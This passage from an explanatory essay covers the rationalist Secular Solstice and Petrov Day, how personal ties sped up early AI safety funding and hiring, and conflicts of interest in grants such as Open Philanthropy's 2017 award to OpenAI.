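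In Arnold's Secular Solstice outline, the evening opens with a welcome and three to five cheerful songs, chosen more for how easy they are to sing than for how well they fit the theme. Short stories between the songs introduce the hardship of winter, the beginnings of astronomy and the rise of civilisation, and make people feel they have joined a tradition rather than just attended a concert. A group activity then helps newcomers meet the people around them. Arnold says organisers can serve alcohol early on but should stop before the mood changes.

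They then put out about a third of the lights, and the songs turn to death, injustice and the progress of science. After another third go out, a speech or reading makes the mood much darker. Arnold suggests "Beyond the Reach of God", in which Yudkowsky describes a universe where nothing prevents the worst from happening. Three sombre songs follow. They should take less than 12 minutes in total, because an audience can't sustain that mood for long.

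Almost all the remaining lights go out. Two singers holding candles lead a quiet song that people know by heart or can repeat line by line, since nobody can read lyrics in the dark. Arnold wants people to feel that they have each other, even if there is no God. Someone then tells a last story, often about a personal hardship, to acknowledge the darkness and give reasons to keep working. The final candle goes out and everyone sits in the dark for a minute.

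People relight their candles while singing "Brighter Than Today", the holiday's anthem. The later songs celebrate the modern world, and a closing reading, such as Carl Sagan's "Pale Blue Dot", is about the future and the scale of the cosmos. A party follows the ceremony.

Reporters saw versions of this ritual in 2014 and 2018. In Oakland, about 130 people, most seemingly under 30, sat with candles in their laps while speakers described their encounters with death, according to Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice*. One reader told them that anyone who wanted a softer universe would have to build it. The choir then sang "Here Comes the Sun".

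By 2018, the New York event had some rituals of its own. Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* describes about 100 people turning to the four points of the compass, putting out LED candles one by one, and later standing to call out "I am here". Daniel Speyer, an engineering lecturer, presided. One song listed ways of disposing of a dead body and ended with a verse about science defeating death.

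Arnold made singing the main activity because he wanted the audience to take part. The music coordinator in Oakland told the crowd that people who sing together forget themselves and feel they belong. An attendee in New York said the previous year's event had turned a group of strangers into a community. Research on singing gives these claims some support. *The Ice-Breaker Effect* (Pearce, Launay and Dunbar, 2015) followed new adult education classes for seven months. People in the singing classes felt close to their group sooner than people in crafts and creative writing classes, but the others had caught up by the end.

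If the same holds at a solstice, newcomers gain the most. Colleagues and housemates who see each other every day probably don't need group singing to feel close. The study also followed classes that met repeatedly, while a solstice is one evening a year.

The event notice *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (2025) warned newcomers to expect "some social pressure to join in the singing". But a woman who wrote about an early New York solstice for The Orbit, an atheist blog site, sang because, for perhaps the first time, she didn't feel anyone expected her to.

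### How extinction and AI entered the programme

Arnold created the holiday partly because of AI. When he described the first gathering, he wrote that somebody might create a vastly powerful AI with almost no warning. But the reports from 2014 and 2018 describe songs and speeches about death, ageing and an uncaring universe, and do not mention AI.

Nuclear war came up in 2017. Arnold recalled in *Eternal Winter, Endless Light* that he had moved to Berkeley shortly before news that North Korea had tested a large warhead and had missiles able to reach the West Coast. He said that passing on knowledge requires mentors, curious children, and a future.

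The speaker in Secular Solstice's *Introduction (Bay 2022)* joked that winter had been staging "sham apocalypses" for 5,012 years. Each year the plants die and the nights lengthen, and then spring comes. This creates a difficulty in using the solstice to think about extinction, because the light always returns, both in nature and at the end of the ceremony, but humanity's survival is not guaranteed.

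In *Future Proofing Solstice*, published five days before the 2025 event, Arnold wrote that the ceremony had stopped helping him in the way he wanted once he put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. He thought he should either say openly that the solstice would not look closely at whether humanity would survive, or find a way to ask the question that would be healthy even if the answer was no. He had spent three years trying to do the second.

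Tchetchetkine (2023), in *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, welcomed a record audience to a Solstice ceremony about whether humanity would survive. Some people found it not dark enough. Ozy Brennan's 2024 ceremony focused instead on the daily lives of people who don't expect to shape the future. Some attendees who were trying to reduce existential risk told Arnold they felt sad that it wasn't for them.

#### The "last Solstice" of 2025

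Arnold hosted the 2025 event in a 490-seat theatre with a live band and a choir of 28. The evening began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". The chandeliers gradually dimmed as the songs and speeches grew sadder. One speaker described having a dead friend's body frozen in the hope that future medicine could revive them.

Near the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this might be the last solstice. After a song about a last lifeboat, the lights slowly rose during more defiant songs. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, adapted an essay by C. S. Lewis about living under the threat of nuclear war. Several people, including Yudkowsky, described how they lived with the possibility of doom. Yudkowsky said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The evening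 closed with Arnold's song about people leaving a dying sun to travel further into space.

The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, so the people singing together included both those who build advanced AI and those who expect it to kill everyone.

Arnold also considered giving AI a part in the ceremony. About three months beforehand, he gave the script to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it for a song about whatever was missing. Claude wrote one about the dull daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing whether the work will succeed. Arnold agreed that the script lacked this. He thought the song was poor but liked the speech that came with it. He cut the segment because the evening was already too long.

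In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold wrote that repeating such a dark programme every year would be a bad mistake. He used the feedback form to look for people who might run later summer or winter solstices. In May 2026, he posted about that year's Bay Area summer solstice under his LessWrong username, Raemon.

The summer event is much lighter. In June 2018 about 100 people travelled by van and car to the cliffs and beaches of the Marin Headlands, north of San Francisco. According to an account on Secular Solstice, rationalists spend most of their time thinking and doing, and it is nice simply to be once a year.

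### A public event or a family holiday

By 2019 Arnold thought people had misunderstood what he was trying to create. He wrote on Facebook that the big New York event was "an advertisement" for the actual solstice, which people should celebrate with close family and friends on 21 December, or whenever the solstice fell. He wanted them to feel that it belonged to them.

Jeff Kaufman, who hosts a large solstice, disagreed in *Big Community Solstice* (2019). He thought the big event served the same purpose as a church whose members take their beliefs seriously, and that atheists could find this in few other places. A small solstice, he argued, would compete with the family Christmas, which many atheists already enjoy. Christmas had become secular in parts of his own family without losing its appeal. He recommended that families gradually change their traditions, as Christians once did with older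 midwinter customs.

At the Christmases Arnold remembered, the singing moved from silly songs to solemn ones, and he wanted the same progression with words he believed. A family that just drops the religious parts of Christmas may lose that progression. Kaufman's argument is stronger for people who mainly value being together.

Practical matters also favour the large event. In the LessWrong discussion of *Big Community Solstice*, a Berlin organiser pointed out that 21 December is usually a working day and that most local members spend Christmas with their families. Berlin's solstice drew about 17 people, and one newcomer said it felt like the most meaningful day of their life. Arnold replied that he would call a gathering of 17 small. He was unsure how the large and small events should ideally relate, but he thought people needed time with the wider community, time with close friends, a serious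 ritual and some simple warmth, in whatever combination suited them.

Rationalists have also disagreed about when to celebrate the solstice. The Bay Area and New York now hold their main events on weekends that bring in travellers, which were 6 and 20 December in 2025, according to *Solstice Season 2025* (2025). In *On the Proper Date for Solstice Celebrations*, a LessWrong member argued that people should keep the astronomical date because a holiday that matters is worth rearranging a schedule for. Arnold's later advice allows both, since anyone who wants a solstice that suits them exactly can invite a few friends to a "smolstice" on the 21st.

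### The objections to ritual

#### Fixing beliefs

A few readers objected soon after Arnold described the first gathering. One asked what would happen if the community sang a catchy song about a core idea for ten years and then learned that the idea was wrong, and said some members would surely want to keep it for tradition's sake. Another reader had made the same complaint to Catholics and was unsettled not to have thought of it this time.

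Arnold replied that the first rule in his ritual book required people to reconsider every ritual each year and change at least one they had never changed before. A third reader thought this would defeat the purpose, because ritual works by repetition and so can strengthen beliefs that people are reasonably sure of but can't help them discover new ones. Someone else answered that being reasonably sure of a belief doesn't make it true. LessWrong advises care with rituals because many affect how people think.

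The programme has changed a great deal. The Lovecraft theme is gone, and Brennan and Arnold led very different ceremonies in successive years. But organisers can more easily notice a dated song than an assumption they all share. Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who attended the 2023 event, gives an example in *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice*. The song "Time Wrote the Rocks" sets geology against the Bible, but Heninger pointed out that many Christians accept that the Earth is old. He thought a modest rewrite would turn it into a song he really liked.

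Arnold knew that the 2025 ceremony could influence people's views on AI. He guessed that fewer than a quarter of the audience were as pessimistic as he was, and he wrote that organisers should not use a "somewhat-hypnotic" evening to shape beliefs. He invited people to rehearsals who he expected would dislike the programme, and he rewrote part of a speech with one of them in the last half hour.

These precautions probably made the speeches fairer, but we can't tell from them whether the evening changed anyone's mind. To find out, organisers would have to ask people to estimate the risk before and after. Even then, some of those who became more worried might have had good reasons.

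#### Distress

The 2025 event upset some people. One attendee who had loved the previous year's solstice left angry and sad, and called the event "depression as a service". The middle hour had stirred up grief they thought they had dealt with, and the hopeful ending seemed weak by comparison. They were still glad the experiment had taken place.

Others left partway through, before the parts Arnold had written to help them. He had told people they could step out, and he planned a gathering around a firepit for anyone who needed to recover. He later regretted not giving a clearer warning at the start of the dark section, apologised, and offered refunds and private conversations.

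Before the event, a reader questioned whether there is a healthy way to believe in the end of the world, any more than there is a healthy way to be in a car crash. Another replied that soldiers in besieged cities have faced likely death together, and that some ways of doing this are clearly better than others. A third noted that those soldiers had jobs to do. A ceremony that prepares people for a struggle may help an AI researcher more than it helps someone who can see nothing to do about AI. Arnold tried to find a speaker who had chosen not to work on the problem at all, but he failed, and he considered this the saddest gap in the programme.

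Many people found the evening valuable. In *Little Echo* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Arnold's view of the odds, described crying as he wrote about it and feeling, against his own judgement, that humanity would win. Another attendee, Amanda Luce, had worried that the theme would exclude newcomers but came away feeling that the service was for people like her. Arnold told Religion News Service that only a small minority of those who gave feedback felt alienated or annoyed. The share was probably higher in the whole audience, since people who walked out early had less reason to fill in a form, although Arnold specifically asked them to.

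One person who stayed away worried about a wider culture in which the biggest rationalist holiday gave people status for being sad in public and speakers competed to make the audience cry. Arnold took this concern seriously. He thought the community's pessimistic predictions were roughly accurate, but that its pessimism had sometimes done harm, as when some rationalists kept up strict Covid-19 precautions for too long.

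#### Resemblance to religion

Some readers disliked the idea of ritual from the beginning. One felt "creeped out" that anybody would design a ritual on purpose. Another didn't mind the songs but thought reading from Yudkowsky's Sequences made the text sound like scripture. Defenders answered that people will keep feeling a need for religion unless something else meets the same social need without false beliefs.

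Arnold accepts the comparison and has called himself a "village priest". Speyer (2024) says in *What is Solstice?* that the aim is to match the emotional weight of religious gatherings "without compromising on truth". The writer at The Orbit, who missed Jewish services after losing her faith, valued the solstice because it left room for sadness, unlike the cheerful atheist assemblies she also attended.

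In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger hoped for modest changes but acknowledged that he could not expect the community to adopt his religion. A commenter replied that preaching humility and acceptance instead of striving would go against one of the holiday's core purposes. So the solstice resembles a church in form, but its message is that people should defeat death, while churches usually teach them to accept it and trust in God.

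### Petrov Day

Rationalists also observe Petrov Day on 26 September. On that date in 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. If he had passed it on as genuine, his superiors might have launched a counterattack.

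Yudkowsky suggested in 2007 that people mark Petrov Day by taking a minute to not destroy the world. Some groups hold a small ceremony with candles and readings. In 2019 the LessWrong team created an online version and sent 125 users individual codes, any one of which could take down the site's front page for a day. Nobody used one. The team repeated the exercise in 2020 with 270 users, and one of them took the page down by entering his code after someone posing as an administrator messaged him that several people had to enter theirs to keep the site running.

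Trust becomes harder to maintain as the group grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of using the code, the chance that nobody does is about 28% with 125 people and 7% with 270. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the chance that nobody in a group of 125 uses it is about 88%. The 2019 outcome, in which nobody used the code, was therefore about three times as likely with the more reliable group, which is encouraging but not strong evidence that the group was reliable.

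The stakes were also low, and the team could tell whose code had been used. Some recipients may have held back to protect their reputations, which is a weaker kind of trustworthiness than Petrov Day celebrates. The 2020 failure came closer to Petrov's situation, because the user received an urgent false message and had to decide whether to believe it.

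## How personal trust sped up early AI safety work

Many of the people who founded, funded and staffed early AI safety organisations knew one another before they worked together, so they could act on each other's requests without the checks a stranger's request would have needed. By contrast, the user who took down LessWrong's front page on Petrov Day in 2020 trusted a message from someone he could not identify. If a housemate had asked him to do it, he could have relied on what he knew of that person or asked them why in person.

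### Why people who know each other act faster

A small research group that wants to hire a stranger has to read applications, set tests, hold interviews and call referees, who may be too polite to mention a serious fault. If a member has lived with the candidate for a year, the group already knows whether the candidate finishes what they start. A friend will also say things in private that a referee would not put in writing.

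Recommendations from trusted colleagues can save grant reviewers time. As an invented example, suppose one in ten strangers who apply for a grant deserves it, compared with one in two applicants recommended by a colleague. A reviewer who spends four hours on each application would need 200 hours to find five good projects among strangers, but only 40 hours among recommended applicants. The saving depends on the colleague's judgement being that good, and a reviewer who reads only recommended applications will miss every good project from a stranger.

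Introducing two people takes little effort, often a single email or a few words at a party. An introduction is still informative because the person making it puts their reputation at risk. An investor who has met three hopeless founders through the same friend will probably ignore that friend's next introduction.

The sociologist James Coleman described this kind of trust in a 1988 essay on social capital. He called a network closed when a person's contacts also know one another. His best-known example was New York's wholesale diamond market, where a merchant would let another examine a bag of stones in private, with no formal insurance against theft or substitution. The merchants shared family, neighbourhood and religious ties, and one who swapped a stone would have lost all of them. Without those ties, each sale would have needed elaborate and expensive guarantees.

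### How a reputation makes honesty pay

Game theory gives a simple condition for when honest dealing pays. Suppose two people deal with each other repeatedly, and one of them can cheat for a one-time gain of g. The other then stops cooperating, which costs the cheater l in every later round. A loss in the next round counts only d times as much as a loss today, where d is between 0 and 1, a loss in the round after that counts d² times as much, and so on. If the cheating becomes known in m relationships, and each of them ends in the same way, the total future loss is:

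m·l·(d + d² + d³ + …) = m·l·d / (1 − d)

Honesty pays when this loss is at least as large as g. Rearranging gives:

d ≥ g / (g + m·l)

With g = 2 and l = 2, if cheating would become known in only one relationship, a person has reason to be honest when d is at least 0.5. If four people would find out, 0.2 is enough. A close community can therefore rely on people who care much less about the future or are less likely to stay, since both traits lower d.

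| Relationships in which cheating becomes known (m) | Lowest d when g = 2 | Lowest d when g = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

(In every case l = 2.)

The right-hand column shows that a tenfold larger temptation can cancel the benefit of a close community. Secrecy also weakens this benefit. If each of four people has only a 50% chance of finding out, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. A visitor who will leave Berkeley at the end of the summer also has less to lose than someone who expects to live there for ten years.

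Even when friends are right to trust someone's honesty, that person can still be a poor researcher, and friends may be slow to notice. Sarah Constantin raised this worry in 2017, when she advised ambitious rationalists to judge colleagues by their track records.

### Why acquaintances matter too

Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter reported on people in a Boston suburb who had recently found jobs through a contact. About 17% had been seeing that contact often at the time, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely. He argued that acquaintances are useful because they move in other circles and so bring information that friends don't have.

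A closed network helps people decide quickly about someone they already know, but it is a poor way to find new investors or unfamiliar ideas. The early AI safety community needed both close ties and ties to outsiders. Its members trusted one another, but they had little money of their own, and few outsiders shared their concerns.

### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to start DeepMind, a London company that would try to build artificial general intelligence. Most investors turned them down. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by an angel investor, quotes Hassabis saying initial funding was "very hard" to find. It also defends the investors who refused, on the grounds that the company had no product or revenue.

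Legg already had contacts in the circle around Yudkowsky. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected very powerful AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, a wealthy technology investor.

Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see DeepMind's three founders the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Thiel and his firm invested £1.4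 million, about $2.25 million, and became the company's first major investor. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel had decided "within the first meeting", although he had never invested outside the United States.

Yudkowsky's introduction gave Hassabis access to Thiel, but Thiel had his own reasons to invest. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. Hassabis had also been planning his approach for a year, so he might have found another way to reach Thiel. Even so, the introduction probably saved him months of pitching to investors who didn't believe in the idea. It is one of the clearest cases of a personal tie speeding something up.

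Hassabis and Legg's connection to Thiel is weaker evidence that group houses mattered. Both men lived in Britain, and Legg reached Thiel through Yudkowsky, by way of a conference and a party. This looks much more like the loose acquaintances Granovetter described than Coleman's closed network.

About two years later, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and Musk invested too. Jaan Tallinn also became a shareholder. In the discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

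Personal ties helped DeepMind much less once it needed large sums. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, which he hated. In 2014 he sold the company to Google, which had offered $650 million.

Personal trust is unnecessary when buyers can judge the work itself. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students auctioned their services after publishing a paper on image recognition that surprised other scientists with the accuracy of its results. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Google won at $44 million. The bidders could judge the work from the paper. DeepMind's founders had nothing comparable to show in 2010, so an introduction to Peter Thiel from someone he knew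 mattered far more to them.

The effect on safety is harder to judge than the effect on speed. DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of AI's risks put them in the best position to protect the world. When they sold the company, they insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and set up an independent board to oversee it. Millicosm says that no such board exists today and that the company sells military technology to the government. Musk, angry about losing his stake in the sale and about Google's optimism, helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a rival. Yudkowsky has since co-written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His introduction clearly helped an AI company start sooner, which by his present views may have made the world less safe.

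### The 2013 effective altruism summit

In June 2013, effective altruist organisations were concentrated in the Bay Area and Oxford. *San Francisco* (2013), a notice for an evening talk, listed the charity evaluator GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage Research in the Bay Area. In Oxford it listed the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the charity The Life You Can Save and the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. The speaker, a visitor from the Oxford group, was in San Francisco only briefly.

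That summer Leverage, a research group whose later history is much darker, invited people from both clusters to spend a week together at its live-in headquarters in Oakland. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* thanked Leverage for hosting "all major strands" of the movement, including groups concerned with poverty, animals and AI. One guest wrote in The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit* about living with 75 other effective altruists, some of whom slept in a second house down the road. HuffPost later reported 60 participants.

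Personal ties also shaped the programme. Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage, had attended a CFAR workshop in July 2012. According to CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective*, he invited CFAR staff to teach because he thought their techniques could make every participant more effective. Because he had already seen the classes, he didn't need to look for a trainer or check references. Hiring a venue and putting out an open call for speakers would probably have taken longer and cost more.

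The week's effects are less clear. The guest from The Life You Can Save praised the people and the conversations, but wrote this on the first day. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) reported that people left the first summit "more inspired and more effective", but it was advertising the next one. It also told LessWrong's readers that reducing existential risk had become a larger part of effective altruism than ever. The New York Times credits Yudkowsky and Tallinn with helping to turn the movement towards AI, though not specifically through the summit. A week in one house could easily have contributed to that shift, but so could blog posts and donations.

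Bringing friends and acquaintances together in a house had been a fast way to begin, but the movement soon outgrew it. The 2014 summit was a weekend conference with a smaller retreat beforehand. *Leverage Research*, a review of the group's record, describes the two summits as a precursor to the EA Global conferences. In 2015, more than 800 people applied to attend one of these conferences at Google's offices, and over 400 came.

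### Hiring at MIRI and the AI companies

The visiting fellows at Benton House were in effect on a long trial, because MIRI could see how they worked and behaved before deciding whether to involve them further. An ordinary employer learns these things after hiring someone. Accounts of the house don't show how many fellows MIRI later hired, so it's impossible to calculate how much time this saved.

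The institute also had few alternatives, because a job advertisement in 2010 would have reached hardly any mathematicians who shared its fears about AI. Much of the advantage therefore came from Yudkowsky's readership, which included people in other countries.

Anthropic is a stronger example of trust among people who had worked together. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists left OpenAI and founded the company, after some of them had tried and failed to get OpenAI's board to push out Sam Altman. They already knew one another's abilities, which a group of strangers would have needed time to learn, and two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. But this trust came mainly from their jobs at OpenAI. Metz and colleagues describe Dario Amodei as having ties to effective altruism, which may have helped the group agree on how to build AI, but they don't say that he and his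 colleagues lived together.

Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic, where he now leads work on alignment. The Spanish technology site Xataka cites his career as a sign of how closely connected these organisations are. His experience could also explain the move, since an AI company hiring for alignment work would naturally consider someone who had already done it at MIRI.

The MATS training programme lets newcomers earn similar trust. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose among the applicants and then see their work over the summer. Vetting people this way takes longer than asking a friend about them, but someone who knows nobody in Berkeley can apply. Those accepted finish with a reference from someone other employers know.

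### Fast grants

Some funders tried to use personal knowledge on a larger scale through regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to several people with good judgement, who can each recommend grants without waiting for a committee. A regranter who has worked with an applicant may need an afternoon to decide, while a committee has to read the application, find outside reviewers and schedule a meeting. Regranting suits small, urgent requests, such as three months' salary for a researcher between jobs. However, regranters may decide whether to fund their friends, a conflict of interest that funders have handled in different ways.

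The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, used regranting in 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients never got the money the fund had promised them. The regranters' knowledge of the applicants did not protect them, because the danger came from the donor. A jury later found that Bankman-Fried had stolen $8 billion from his customers. In the terms of the repeated game, his gain from cheating, g, was enormous, and losing his reputation among a few hundred effective altruists and rationalists could do little to deter him.

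### The Constellation office

Constellation is a shared office and research centre for AI safety in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022, Redwood Research ran it, and the people working there included staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism. A researcher there could ask about another group's experiment at lunch, while a stranger would have had to send an email and might not have received a reply.

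Constellation also put funders and researchers in the same building, which made useful introductions very easy for those inside. It had no application form at that time, and people got in mainly through organisations that already had a place there. A capable researcher without contacts might not have known how to ask for a desk.

Constellation has since taken on more formal functions. It now offers support to founders of new organisations, and its *Network & Research* advertises weekly talks and events under the slogan "Getting the right people in the same room". In November 2025 it held a day-long workshop where people from industry could question safety researchers. Events like these can create weak ties between people who would not meet at a Berkeley dinner party.

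The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal have both reported on Constellation's office. Xataka, summarising the Journal's account, calls Constellation the headquarters of the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse and says that this network has influenced Anthropic's internal culture and the debate over regulation. That influence doesn't show that anyone worked faster, and Constellation's description of its own benefits is weak evidence because it has desks and programmes to promote. It is plausible that colleagues in one building exchange information faster than colleagues in different cities, but a list of tenants isn't enough to establish whether this produced better research, or the same research sooner.

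### Failures, money and talent

People remember the introductions that worked. The *'small groups' directory*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, collects close groups that had surprisingly large effects, including the Bloomsbury Group in London and the mathematicians who met in a café in Lwów. Such a list can show that small groups sometimes do extraordinary things, but not how often, because nobody compiles the close groups that, like Dragon Army, left little for outsiders to judge.

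The record of the early AI safety community has the same problem. If Yudkowsky introduced 50 founders to investors and only one introduction mattered, we would still have the same Thiel story. The record also leaves out bad projects that got money quickly because a friend vouched for them, and good ones that never got any because nobody did.

Money is another explanation for the speed. According to The New York Times, the rationalist and effective altruist movements have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, research labs and think tanks. A billionaire can approve a grant quickly, even to a stranger, because there are few people to consult. Talent also matters, since engineers who could get well-paid jobs at Google would probably have built organisations fairly quickly anywhere.

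Other groups also do business through friends. Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers in the summer of 2015, and OpenAI launched by the end of that year. In 2018, when OpenAI needed money, Altman ran into Microsoft's chief executive at a conference in Sun Valley, and the two companies closed a deal in 2019. Compared with a typical Silicon Valley network, rather than with people who have no contacts, rationalists might have had no advantage in speed. Their ties probably mattered most between about 2005 and 2015, when hardly anyone else would pay for work on AI risk.

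Offices such as Constellation could provide a better comparison because they turn people away. If an office ranked its applicants, it could follow those just above and just below the cutoff for two years and record when each person found funding, joined a team or published a result. The two groups would be about equally promising at the start, so a large difference would be good evidence that a place in the office helped. That difference would still combine the effect of meeting new people with the effects of a free desk, regular meals and the office's reputation.

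## Conflicts of interest in AI safety funding

The personal ties that helped early AI safety groups raise money quickly also created conflicts of interest for some funders. A grant-maker who shares a house with an applicant knows things about them that an application form would not reveal, but also has to go on living with them after rejecting the application.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived clash between someone's private interests and their official duties. The private interest may be money, a friendship, a romance or a grudge. Having a conflict is not misconduct, because the conflict exists before the person decides anything and remains even if they decide well.

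The most obvious harm is a biased decision. A grant-maker may fund a friend's weak project that they would have rejected from a stranger, or reject a strong one because of an old quarrel. They may not notice the bias.

People who hope for a grant next year may also avoid criticising the funder or projects run by the funder's friends. Ordinary workplace rules do little about this. Julia Wise, a community liaison at CEA, pointed out in *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023) that those rules cover giving a contract to a brother's company or dating a colleague, but not the situation of someone whose whole social circle sees them as able to hand out money.

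Donors can also lose trust in a sound decision because they can't tell it from a biased one. Hamish Hobbs made this point in the comments on Oliver Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020), a draft of conflict-of-interest rules for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from public donations. Hobbs thought lost trust often did more damage than actual misuse of power. He proposed asking whether customers at an average pub would find the process legitimate or fishy.

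These harms need different remedies. Removing the conflicted person from the decision can reduce bias. Disclosing the conflict can help donors judge the decision but doesn't make it fairer. Neither does much to encourage applicants hoping for funding to speak up.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The case is unusually well documented because Open Philanthropy published both its reasoning and its staff's personal ties to OpenAI.

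Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it mainly wanted a partnership with OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, basic research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations in industry that best combined top researchers, advanced work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It expected a close relationship with one of them to help it promote safety from inside and get to know leading researchers. It justified making its grant to OpenAI much larger than its others in the field by arguing that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than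 groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties near the end of the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei.

The two housemates therefore worked for the recipient and advised the funder at the same time. Open Philanthropy said its high opinion of OpenAI and DeepMind depended largely on its technical advisers' views, though it also consulted other organisations, including AI labs. It did not say how much Amodei or Christiano contributed to that opinion, who investigated the grant, or whether Karnofsky stepped back from any part of the decision.

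Open Philanthropy counted some of these ties as an advantage. It expected "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's, and their shared location in San Francisco, to make communication more productive. This was probably true, but the same relationships could also have made Karnofsky too confident in OpenAI's leaders, so disclosure alone couldn't settle whether the decision was fair.

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger partnership. This is evidence against the suspicion that two OpenAI researchers persuaded their housemate at Open Philanthropy to fund their employer, though Open Philanthropy's proposal could still have been biased.

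### From OpenAI to Anthropic

People still disagree about how Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant affected OpenAI. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got going without the grant. It would probably have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner, or received more from its other donors, in this participant's view. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have run out of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

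Neither of them addressed whether the partnership would produce concrete changes at OpenAI, the question Open Philanthropy had set for its own reviews. Answering it would require knowing what Karnofsky said in board meetings and what OpenAI would have done without him.

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. She co-founded Anthropic with Dario and other former OpenAI staff in 2021 and became its president. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. The rules for grants didn't apply because he was buying a share of the company.

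In an interview soon after Anthropic was founded, Karnofsky said that he and his wife owned equity in the company and that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" about it. He was still helping to direct Open Philanthropy's spending at the time. AI safety funders judge proposals from people who study, criticise or want to regulate AI companies, and many of those proposals could affect Anthropic's value.

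By 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic himself, and he no longer held a grant-making job while married to the head of an AI company. But staff at Coefficient Giving may still have to consider proposals from critics of Anthropic, where their former boss now works.

### Disclosure

Readers know about the house because Open Philanthropy published the grant page five months before it generally stopped disclosing relationships in public. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most earlier disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant. It thought some disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. The absence of similar published cases after 2017 is therefore very weak evidence that there were none.

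Staff still had to disclose conflicts of interest to the people who approved grants. Coefficient Giving now asks everyone who investigates grants to list relationships that could create a conflict and to update the list at least once a year. The list includes relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews it and recommends whether the investigator should only tell the other approvers, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or leave the case entirely. The choice depends on how strong the tie is, how unfair the decision might look and whether anyone else could do the work.

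Coefficient Giving also generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, and suggests they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. A seat like Karnofsky's would now be an exception. Commenters on Wise's guidance disagreed about how much board seats matter. One had heard that grant-makers outside effective altruism often take seats on the boards of projects they fund. Jeff Kaufman replied that a funder taking a seat to supervise its money is different from a fund's employee already holding one when the charity applies.

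Internal disclosure informs the people who decide, but donors have to trust that those people used the information well. A commenter using the name Larks said the secrecy made them trust Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, and thought other funds should not copy it. Open Philanthropy advises a few very rich people who can ask its staff anything, but small donors to the Long-Term Future Fund know only what its managers publish.

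### The argument over housemates and partners

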